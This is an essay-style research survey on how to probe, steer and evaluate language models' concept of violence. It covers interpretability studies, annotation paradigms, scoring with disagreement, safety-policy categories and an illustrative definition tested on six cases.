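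To establish a definition, a researcher would have to steer along each criterion separately. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) takes this approach with generics, which are sentences like "tigers have stripes" that people accept despite the exceptions. The study takes factors that psychologists use to explain these judgments and tests whether shifting a model's internal states along each factor's direction changes the model's judgments as that factor predicts.

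For violence, the factors would include force, injury, intent and consent. In the example, steering towards force would change the insult's label, but steering towards humiliation never would. A factor would be necessary if nothing else could make up for its absence. If steering strongly towards intent and injury could make up for a lack of force, the model's rule would be closer to a prototype.

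### Whose boundary the probe finds

The broad and narrow probes classify the insult in opposite ways, even though they use the same activations from the same model, only because the labellers labelled the training examples differently. Similarly, a team that trained a probe on Democrats' answers about soldiers and civilians could report that the model shares the Democrats' concept of political violence, while a team that used Republicans' answers could report that it shares the Republicans' concept.

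Training the model itself on people's labels raises the same problem. Abdelhalim and Regneri (2025), in *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts*, reached an F1 score of up to 0.93 for detecting violence and 0.86 for sorting it into finer categories, with the help of fine-tuning. This is useful to historians who want to apply one scheme to a whole library. The scores show that models can learn a scheme, but not what the models classified as violence before fine-tuning.

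One control is to fit the probe only to cases that people and the model label the same way, then apply it to cases where they differ. In the example, training on the stabbing, the beating and the picnic gives w = (4, 2) and b = −14. The insult then scores 4 + 8 − 14 = −2, a probability of 0.12, so the probe's label matches the model's and not the broad labeller's.

The test needs several disputed cases, including some that the model labels "violence" and most people don't, and some where the reverse is true. A probe that answered "not violence" to anything unusual would appear to follow the model on insults, but it would fail on the TV host who cuts off a guest, which most of the models in the radio study labelled "violence" and most listeners didn't.

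Researchers can also train a probe on a made-up category, such as harm done indoors. If that probe is as accurate as the one for violence, high accuracy shows only that the activations contain enough information to separate many categories.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, made a similar comparison using requests to chatbots. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a direction that seems to separate harmful requests from harmless ones might only separate requests the model refuses from those it answers. These two ways of dividing requests differ when the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

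The team studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed one average activation for harmful requests it refused and another for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by the human label, so harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused or answered.

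Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. To distinguish the directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

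This is unusually good evidence that a model uses a direction. The harmfulness direction produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other, so it can't simply push the model towards yes or no. It could still make the model judge the request as bad in general, because a bad request deserves a refusal and probably causes harm. Asking the steered model about another fault, such as bad spelling, would help rule this out.

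The result doesn't show where the boundary of harm lies, because the labels came from public collections of requests in which the harmful ones were mostly blatant. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) has the same limitation. It trained 55 probes, one for each subcategory of harm, and reports high accuracy on held-out data for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Each probe had ten harmful prompts and ten everyday instructions, so it could do well by detecting a topic or alarming vocabulary. A violence probe trained this way could make easy distinctions, such as telling a question about stabbing from a request for a recipe.

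A model's answer about violence might likewise disagree with its earlier activations. For example, a model might label the insult "non-violence" even though its activations group the insult with beatings, because some later step produces the narrower answer. If so, a better prompt might recover a boundary closer to the listeners'. Recovering that boundary by prompting would be harder if the activations group the insult with peaceful events such as picnics.

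### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, a theory from psychology, traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Violence falls mainly under care, whose opposite is harm.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (those five and liberty) on small open models and measured the cosine between the probes' directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The narrow and broad directions in the invented example have a cosine of 0.71. The moral directions averaged 0.26, and a matched set of non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. That could be moral content or emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson does not rule out.

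Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, largely did the labelling in this study by writing the moral sentences and their neutral partners from hand-written examples. The probes may therefore have recovered Claude's concept of care and harm. Each probe also had 2,049 parameters to fit from 64 sentences. That can be enough data to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, but it may leave the probe's exact direction, and therefore the angles, uncertain.

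The study also used 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Most of the direction for each kind of dilemma lay outside the plane of its two foundations, though part of it lay within. Violence that some people consider justified can present a similar conflict, such as the one between care and authority when the police officer breaks a gunman's wrist. If the model represents violence the way it represents these dilemmas, a probe trained on clear cases such as beatings and picnics may score the officer's case wrongly, because the model would represent it as more than a mixture of care and authority.

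Human-written text is a harder test. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built directions for five moral foundations in 14 models from short scenarios, then applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a post labelled with a foundation scores higher than a comparison post; random guessing gives 0.5. For the models before instruction training, the median AUC was highest for authority, at 0.61, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.56. These figures come from the layer where each direction worked best, so they somewhat overstate performance. Directions this weak would misclassify a large share of individual posts, although Yu and colleagues conclude that models distinguish the foundations in a way that aligns with human judgments.

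Instruction training made the care foundation easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not work in the next version.

The team also used sparse autoencoders. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature related to care responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress. In Qwen2.5 7B, one responded to bullying and coercion. If these names are right, the models could support both a narrow and a broad conception of violence, since they represent bodily and psychological harm separately. But GPT-5.1 proposed the names after reading the texts that activated each feature most, and people then checked them. It is also unknown whether these features affect what the models call violence.

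To test whether the models use their representations of moral foundations, Yu and colleagues steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about moral views. Steering towards a foundation raised the model's score on that foundation, and steering away lowered it. The effect was nearly linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

### Steering towards "bad" or towards "yes"

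A questionnaire score can rise because a model cares more about suffering or because it agrees more readily. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give a reason to worry about this in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as one that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers.

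Steering along the same line also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative. The line had a correlation of 0.995 with the direction that separated true statements from false ones, for example about whether "a" comes before "b". Steering had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues conclude that this one line represents both "good" and "true". When they steered the model towards a wrong answer, it often gave a made-up reason for it, for instance that "ice" precedes "house" because "i" comes before "h".

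"Violence" is a word for something bad, so a supposed violence direction could overlap heavily with this axis. Changing the wording of the question can test for this. If the permitted answers are "violence" and "non-violence", a push towards "bad" should make the model answer "violence" more often. If the question is "Is this violence?", the same push may make it answer "no" more often, because "no" is at the same end of the axis as "bad". A push along a genuine violence direction should make the model classify more acts as violence under both wordings.

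The invented reasons also weaken one of the subject's early tests, which is whether a model gives the same reasons as people. A steered model can explain why an act is violence even when a number that a researcher added caused its answer.

### The nearest thing to a map of violence

No published study appears to have mapped the boundary of violence inside a language model. The closest is *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), which simulates conflict between groups of model-driven agents and uses a direction for hostility in a model's activations. To find this direction, the researchers put a model in tense situations between groups, told it to respond in a hostile or a non-hostile way, and subtracted the average activation for the non-hostile behaviour from the average for the hostile behaviour.

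The instructions gave violent, hateful, intimidating and disruptive behaviour as examples of hostility. That suits a simulation of conflict, but it groups a punch, a slur, a threat and a roadblock together. The resulting direction can't show whether the model distinguishes between these cases, which are the ones people argue about.

A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "violence" wouldn't show that a model has the concept of violence either. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a feature in one of Anthropic's models that is active when the model flatters its user. A model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may track a behaviour rather than a concept. Similarly, a feature that is active during fight scenes might track a genre of fiction. A researcher would have to check whether it is also active for a slow poisoning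 and inactive for a furious game of tennis.

### Typicality

The physical-prototype explanation of the radio results assumes that a model's concept of violence has a prototype. If it does, the model's activations should reflect how typical each case is. Evidence from everyday nouns casts doubt on this prediction. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture.

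They first sorted the items into groups by their activations and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. They then measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. The layers that were best for sorting did worse on typicality than the input layer.

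A model could therefore group items much as people do while barely distinguishing typical examples from atypical ones. For violence, it might include both a stabbing and a shove without treating the stabbing as the clearer case. But closeness to a category's name is only one possible measure of typicality. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that separate possible events from impossible and nonsensical ones, and found that models distinguish them more reliably than earlier work had suggested. A direction fitted to typicality ratings might likewise capture typicality better than distance from the word "bird" does.

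Newer models also disagree with people about typicality when researchers ask them directly. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested 28 combinations of model and prompt on which events are typical. Only GPT-5.4, when it reasoned first, had a kappa above 0.4 on both measures (0.43 and 0.51). The questions were about what usually happens, not which events best exemplify a concept, so the results are only indirect evidence about the concept of violence.

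Models and people can also give similar ratings but differ in how they relate the items to one another. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), people and four models rated 240 sentences for traits such as sarcasm and slang. The ratings were close, but the patterns of similarity among the sentences differed, most of all for idioms and Gen Z slang. Similarly, a model and a person could both rate the insult six out of ten for violence but disagree about whether it is more like a slap or a rude joke.

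### A bodily concept in a model without a body

Typical cases of violence involve bodies, which language models don't have. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested how much lacking a body affects word meanings. It compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with existing human ratings. The study calls the models' ratings representations, but it did not compare activations.

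Seven of the scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, including emotional arousal and how good or bad a thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a sense, such as smell or touch, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand or torso. The table counts the scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than two people's ratings are to each other.

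| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also measured how closely the models' word similarities correlated with people's. Compared with the non-sensorimotor domain, the correlation for the two OpenAI models was about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain and about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both domains, with no significant difference between the two domains. They summarise these results as a decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor, which describes the OpenAI models better than the Google ones.

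Even so, the radio study suggests that models aren't worst at judging physical violence. The models that didn't call nearly everything violence agreed with listeners about groping far more often than about the public insult. A model can label a punch as violence without knowing how one feels, because the word "punch" is nearly enough. The scales for emotion and for good and bad, on which the models did best, are also probably more relevant to the label than how far people experience something with their torso.

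A model's lack of a body could matter more when a label depends on degree. A hand on someone's arm may be a greeting, a restraint or an assault, and people can draw on memory to judge how much force it would take to hold someone still. Writers seldom describe that force, and Xu and colleagues suggest that motor experience is hard to learn from text partly because people describe it less often. Training on images may make up for some of this. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images, and its advantage was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, though both models are now several generations old.

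A direct test would have people and current models rank 20 descriptions of physical contact, from a tap on the shoulder to a chokehold, by how violent they are, and then do the same with 20 insults. If having a body matters to the concept of violence, the models' rankings should differ from people's more for physical contact than for insults.

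## Writing and scoring a definition for an evaluation

Before asking a model whether protesters who block a road commit violence, an evaluator has to decide which answer to mark correct. Among the radio listeners, 59 per cent answered "non-violence", 17 per cent "violence" and 24 per cent "it depends". If the evaluation tests whether the model can report common usage among those listeners, "non-violence" is correct. If it tests whether the model can report the spread of opinion, the model should give approximately these three percentages. If it tests whether the model can apply a stipulated definition, the correct answer depends only on that definition.

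An app that teaches English needs a model that follows common usage, because a learner who asks whether a shove is violence wants to know how other people will understand the word. A website needs a model that applies its written policy, even to posts that most people would classify differently. A journalist who asks whether a roadblock is violence needs to know how opinion is divided, because a plain "no" would hide that two listeners in five didn't give that answer.

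| Target | Question for the model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common usage | Would most adults in Italy call this violence? | The majority label in a survey of Italian adults |
| Stipulated definition | Is this violence under the definition below? | Whatever the definition implies |
| Spread of opinion | Of 100 adults in Italy, how many would call this violence? | The label distribution in the survey |

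The question "Is this violence?" doesn't specify what is being tested, so a model that gives an unexpected answer may have misjudged common usage, ignored a policy or taken one side of a dispute. In a test of common usage, the evaluator should either leave out items on which people are closely divided or accept "people disagree" as the correct answer.

### From a word to a score

Social scientists have measured contested concepts, such as democracy and ideology, for decades. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, that evaluators should learn from social scientists' methods. The paper divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people give a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things an observer can check. The instrument is whatever produces the scores,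 including annotation guidelines and scoring rules. The measurements are the scores.

The background concept of violence ranges from a punch to an unjust economy, which Galtung counts as violence. An evaluator might systematise the concept as "intentional use of force likely to injure a person", then build an instrument from 200 short descriptions, a prompt and an answer key. Evaluators who test common usage also need to systematise the concept, because they have to specify whose usage they are measuring.

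According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers for two popular tests of stereotyping had only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Separating the levels also lets more people take part. Staff at a shelter for abused women, for example, can easily spot that a definition of violence leaves out starvation, even if they have no opinion about a scoring rule.

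*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how to check the results for reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement stays the same when the thing measured hasn't changed. The paper's example is an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A violence test has the same fault if rerunning it on the same model greatly changes the score. Validity, which has several aspects, is the extent to which the scores mean what they are supposed to mean.

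| Check | Question for a test of violence |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover what it should and nothing else, and do the items test every part of it? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with those from another sound test of the same concept? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores track something else, such as swearing? |
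| Predictive validity | Do the labels predict related facts outside the test, such as which posts frighten their targets? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already know, such as that people rate intended harm as more violent? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when someone acts on the scores? |

An evaluator can check the face and content validity of a definition before writing any items. Most of the other checks need scores, and a bad result could come from either the definition or the instrument. To find out which, the evaluator can build a second instrument from the same definition, for example by giving the definition to trained annotators as well as to a model. If their labels differ, at least one instrument is faulty. If both label surgery as violence, the definition probably needs an exception.

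Discriminant validity matters particularly for violence because it is tempting to score alarming words instead. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health programmes that used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients, and in one programme they made up only 18 per cent of those selected. Similarly, using words like "kill" as a stand-in for violence would flag many murders, but also the TV host who stops a guest from calling for people's elimination.

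Writing a systematised concept is hard even with help. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 model to write specifications for "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy". Each specification consists of sentence patterns with slots, such as a target group and a hateful expression, and each slot has a list of permitted values with criteria for each. For hate-based rhetoric, two specifications by o3 and one that the researchers had drawn from published work all scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, a specification that o3 wrote from a simple prompt scored 4. Only one expert rated each concept, and both experts were co-authors, so these scores are weak evidence about AI assistance. They do suggest that a published definition can seem clear and still be hard to turn into rules.

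For violence, the conditions the philosophers disagree about would make good slots. A designer would have to fill in the means, the intention, the target and the victim's consent, and would notice if the definition left one out.

### Inviting annotators' views or enforcing one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one view stated in the guidelines. An evaluation needs descriptive labels if it measures common usage or the spread of opinion, and prescriptive labels if it applies a stipulated definition.

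The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
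|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the groups without detailed guidelines, chance alone would produce about 67 per cent agreement, calculated from these kappas, so 73 per cent is only about six points better than chance. The short definition did no better than asking people how they felt. A paragraph at the top of a questionnaire is therefore unlikely to make annotators apply a stipulated definition of violence, and they also need rulings on difficult cases.

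Annotators can agree closely on a bad definition. If their guidelines say that a whale is a fish, they will agree that whales are fish. A low kappa points to careless annotators or unclear guidelines when the labels are prescriptive, but with descriptive labels it may simply mean that people disagree, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets fall between the two, because their creators neither surveyed opinion properly nor enforced a rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky, is clearly prescriptive. It reports that two annotators disagreed about 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 of them by discussion and refined the guidelines as they went. A third annotator decided the other ten, and later 283 more from two sets that remained difficult despite the guidelines.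 Most of the disputes were about rude, intolerant or threatening posts. The final labels can be used to test whether a model follows these guidelines, but they don't record what Bluesky's users think, and users could disagree with the labels particularly on posts like the public insult.

Language models can do some of this labelling. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) treats a model like a new annotator. The model labels some documents, and the researchers compare its labels with reference labels and revise the guidelines before the next round. A designer who does this for violence should keep some items back for a final test, since the guidelines can end up working mainly on the practice items.

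*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises against using models as annotators where "human expert disagreement is substantively meaningful rather than mere noise". This advice is clearly right for descriptive labels, because a test of whether models use "violence" as people do would be circular if a model supplied the people's answers. It seems too strict for prescriptive labels, because a model can help apply a published rule if people check a sample of its work, even when people still disagree about which rule to choose.

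### Keeping disagreement in the labels

If researchers publish every annotator's answer instead of only the majority label, they and others can decide later how to combine the answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on datasets that preserve disagreement. In one item, four annotators rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" paraphrases "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, suggests mild agreement that the questions are similar, but two annotators gave negative ratings and the other two gave strongly positive ones.

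In one of the competition's two tasks, a system predicted the distribution of labels for each item. For unordered labels, the organisers scored this by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Suppose everyone rates an insult 6 out of 10 for violence. A model that always answers 7 and a model that always answers 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the worst possible, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 5.

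Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it after Giulia Rizzi, who was one of them, and her colleagues found in 2024 that it gave counterintuitive results. A perfect prediction scores 0 if all the annotators agree but about 0.69 if they split evenly between two labels, so a model could look worse on insults than on beatings only because people disagree more about insults.

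In the other task, a system predicted what each annotator would say. For yes-or-no labels, the error rate on an item is the share of the annotators whose answers the system got wrong:

ER = (1/a) Σ |tₖ − pₖ|

Here a is the number of annotators, tₖ is annotator k's real label (1 or 0), and pₖ is the predicted label. If two annotators call an insult violence and two don't, a system that predicts all four labels wrongly has an error rate of 1, even though its predicted distribution matches the real one. A researcher testing whether a model can account for why particular people disagree needs this stricter measure.

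Estimating the distribution of answers accurately takes many annotators per item. The competition's irony dataset has about five. On an item that divides the population evenly, the split among five randomly chosen people will differ from the true split by 0.19 on average. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 annotators, but it covered only 15 examples. For violence, a few dozen well-chosen cases with several hundred answers each would be more useful than thousands of cases with five answers each.

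A distribution of answers can still misrepresent what raters think if the rating form makes each of them pick only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. They recommend asking for every answer the rater considers reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it.

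Suppose that 30 people in 100 think only "violence" is a reasonable label for the insult, 20 think only "non-violence" is, and 50 think either is. If 80 per cent of those 50 choose "violence" when they have to pick, the recorded share is:

0.30 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.70

A model could find the same answers reasonable as often as people do, but choose "violence" only 20 per cent of the time when it accepts both. Its recorded share of "violence" answers would be 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.40, so it would fail to match the majority label even though it agrees with people about what could count as violence and differs only in how it breaks ties. Guerdan and colleagues found that this problem can affect which model is selected as a judge. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method selected one that performed 34 per cent worse than the one their method selected.

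### How safety policies delimit violence

Developers already publish categories called "violence", but they cover different things. OpenAI defines its moderation tool's violence category as "Content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and has a further category for graphic detail. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* uses the same wording and applies it to text and images.

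This definition concerns what the content shows, so it covers a war photograph and also a report of a fatal car crash in which nobody was violent. It contains the word "violence" itself, so we can't use it to decide whether an insult is violence. OpenAI has separate categories for harassment, threatening harassment and hate, and the insult more likely belongs in one of those. A low violence score for the insult would therefore be poor evidence that the tool has a narrow concept of violence.

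MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, instead classifies answers by what they might lead someone to do. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* describes an early version of the MLCommons safety test, in which the category "violent crimes" covers answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. A chatbot's explanation of how to poison a relative falls into this category even if it never describes an injury, but a stabbing scene in a crime novel doesn't necessarily.

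The MLCommons taxonomy also focuses on activities that are illegal in most countries, which makes its boundary depend on the law. For example, a police officer who lawfully breaks a gunman's wrist has committed no crime. Melis and colleagues advise against this kind of dependence in definitions of hate speech, preferring not to rely on the phrase "protected groups" because it needs its own definition and varies with laws and cultures. "Violent crime" has the same drawback, although a company that mainly wants to avoid helping criminals may reasonably accept it.

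Both categories are reasonable for their purposes, and neither is meant to define violence in general. But comparing rates between them can be misleading. A model used to write war novels could have a high rate of violent content by OpenAI's definition and a rate of zero by MLCommons's.

### A definition and six cases

The definition below is the author's illustration, written for a website that has a separate policy on harassment.

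> Violence is intentionally using force or any other means likely to injure or kill a person, or attempting or threatening to do so. Poisoning counts, as does withholding food or care from a dependant to harm them. Sexual contact without consent counts. Damage to property counts only if the agent means to frighten or endanger someone. Words count only if they threaten injury or belong to a repeated or organised campaign of abuse against one person. Accidents, single insults, treatment the patient has agreed to, emergency rescue, and contact sport within its rules do not count. It makes no difference whether the act was lawful or justified. Answer "it depends" only if the description omits a fact these rules require, and name the fact. Do not answer "it depends" because people disagree about the case.

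| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A woman posts one insult under a former colleague's photograph. | Not violence | It is a single insult with no threat. |
| A group organises to post insults about one man. | Violence | It is an organised campaign against one person. |
| Protesters sit down and block a road. | Not violence | They neither use nor threaten anything likely to injure. |
| A police officer tackles a gunman and breaks his wrist. | Violence | The tackle was likely to injure, and justification makes no difference. |
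| A stranger smashes the windows of an empty parked car. | It depends | Did he mean to frighten or endanger someone? |
| A government uses the military against civilians. | It depends | What did the soldiers do? |

The definition is non-moralised, so the website can call the officer's tackle violence without blaming him. It also differs from the usage of the radio listeners, most of whom called a public insult violence. The designer accepts this difference because the harassment policy already covers single insults, but that reason would not apply to a website without such a policy.

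The rule allows "it depends" only when a fact is missing. On the listeners' form, that answer could also mean that a listener felt torn even with all the facts. A tester can check whether a model has identified the right missing fact by supplying it. If the stranger leaves a note on the car saying that its owner is next, the label should change to "violence".

Cases that people still dispute when they have the facts need different treatment. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses a collection of social media posts that includes each annotator's rating. It measures disagreement by how widely the ratings vary, and tests whether signals from AI systems can identify the quarter of posts with the most disagreement. A website could send such posts to a human moderator, who would still apply the policy but could notice when it produces a result that many users would find absurd.

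The definition has gaps. A prison doctor who force-feeds a hunger striker is treating a patient who has not agreed, but might call it emergency rescue, and the definition doesn't settle whether the doctor is right. It also doesn't specify how many insults make a campaign, or whether 200 strangers who join in without an organiser are part of one. Röttger and colleagues think that guidelines can only approximate a clear judgment on every case, and their control group's results suggest that one paragraph is too short for this. A pilot with a few annotators would expose the most common gaps, and the designer could then add rulings with examples.

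### What pooling hides

In the YouGov survey, 89 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans said that using the military against civilians is political violence. If each party has equal weight, the average is (89 + 34) / 2 = 61.5 per cent, which is 27.5 points from each party's figure. The table compares four hypothetical models by how often they answer "violence". The distances are total variation distances, with all answers other than "violence" grouped together.

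| Share of "violence" answers | Matches pooled majority | Distance from pool | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89%, like Democrats | Yes | 0.275 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 34%, like Republicans | No | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 61.5%, like the pool | Yes | 0 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.385 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

Three of these models get the same score on majority accuracy, including the one that always gives the same answer. Distance from the pooled distribution gives a perfect score to a model that resembles neither party. It also gives equal scores to the two models that copy the parties, although those two are far apart. Only the separate distances from each party show whose usage each model follows.

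Averaging the separate distances would lose that information again. For any model that answers "violence" between 34 and 89 per cent of the time, the two distances add up to 0.55, so their average is always 0.275. Ranking models by the larger of their two distances favours a model midway between those two rates, which may be a sensible compromise for some purposes but does not describe how anyone uses the word.

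Majority labels can also consistently favour one party even when both have equal weight. About 25 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans said that celebrating a public figure's death was "violence", for an average of about 42.5 per cent. The pooled majority therefore counts the item about soldiers as violence and the celebration as not violence, as most Democrats do. A model that copied the Democratic majority would get both items right, and one that copied the Republican majority would get both wrong. The labels match the Democratic majority because Democrats were more united than Republicans on each item.

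Equal weight is also a choice. If Democrats made up less than about 29 per cent of the sample and Republicans made up the rest, the pooled majority on the soldiers would switch to "not violence". A researcher who recruits annotators without asking about their politics could therefore set the answer key by accident. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found a similar difference among paid annotators who labelled posts about an American election. Conservatives labelled more posts "hate speech" than others did, and fewer "speculation".

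Scoring each group separately requires enough people in every group, and a researcher who tries dozens of ways to divide the sample will find some large gaps by chance. It is safer to choose the groups in advance, for reasons related to the concept. Political party is an obvious choice for political violence, but for insults it might be better to compare people who have suffered online abuse with people who haven't.

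### The objection that every definition takes a side

A critic could say that this procedure merely disguises a political decision, since whoever defines violence decides who gets a pejorative label. Under the illustrative definition, the officer is violent and the people blocking the road are not, and many voters would see that as taking the protesters' side. Leaving the word undefined doesn't avoid the problem, because annotators then apply their own politics and nobody can see how.

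Jacobs and Wallach accept much of this. They discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants with a high rating were equally likely to reoffend. Other researchers then showed that such a system cannot be fair in both senses when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The two sides disagreed about what fairness is, although they seemed to be arguing about statistics. Jacobs and Wallach want people to have such arguments openly, as arguments about values, so that the people the system affects can join in.

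The best reply to the critic is therefore to make the choice of definition easy to criticize. Röttger and colleagues note that when guidelines state a view explicitly, people can "review, challenge and disagree with" it. An evaluator can also report the results under rival definitions, as the next table does for two invented models. The narrow definition counts only intentional, destructive physical force, including force against property, and the broad one counts any deliberate harm to a person's body, mind or property.

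| Case | Illustrative | Narrow | Broad | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public insult | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Organised insults | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocked road | No | No | No | No | No |
| Officer's tackle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty car | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military against civilians | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

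Under the illustrative definition, both models get four of the six cases right, so a reader who saw only that score would think them interchangeable. Under the narrow definition, Model X gets four right and Model Y gets six. Under the broad definition, Model X gets six and Model Y gets four. Scoring the models under the narrow and broad definitions reveals that they disagree about insults.

This reply works better for research than for enforcement. A researcher can report results under three definitions, but a website has to either leave a post up or take it down, and it helps a user little to learn that their post would have stayed up under another definition. Jacobs and Wallach's question about consequences applies here, because a definition that is harmless in a research paper may silence people when a company enforces it. The people most likely to lose posts should have a say before the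 policy takes effect.

The evaluator also chooses the rival definitions, and could pick only those that make a favoured model score well. Letting critics nominate the rivals would help guard against this. So would publishing every test item with each model's label, because someone who rejects all three definitions could then write a fourth and recalculate the scores.
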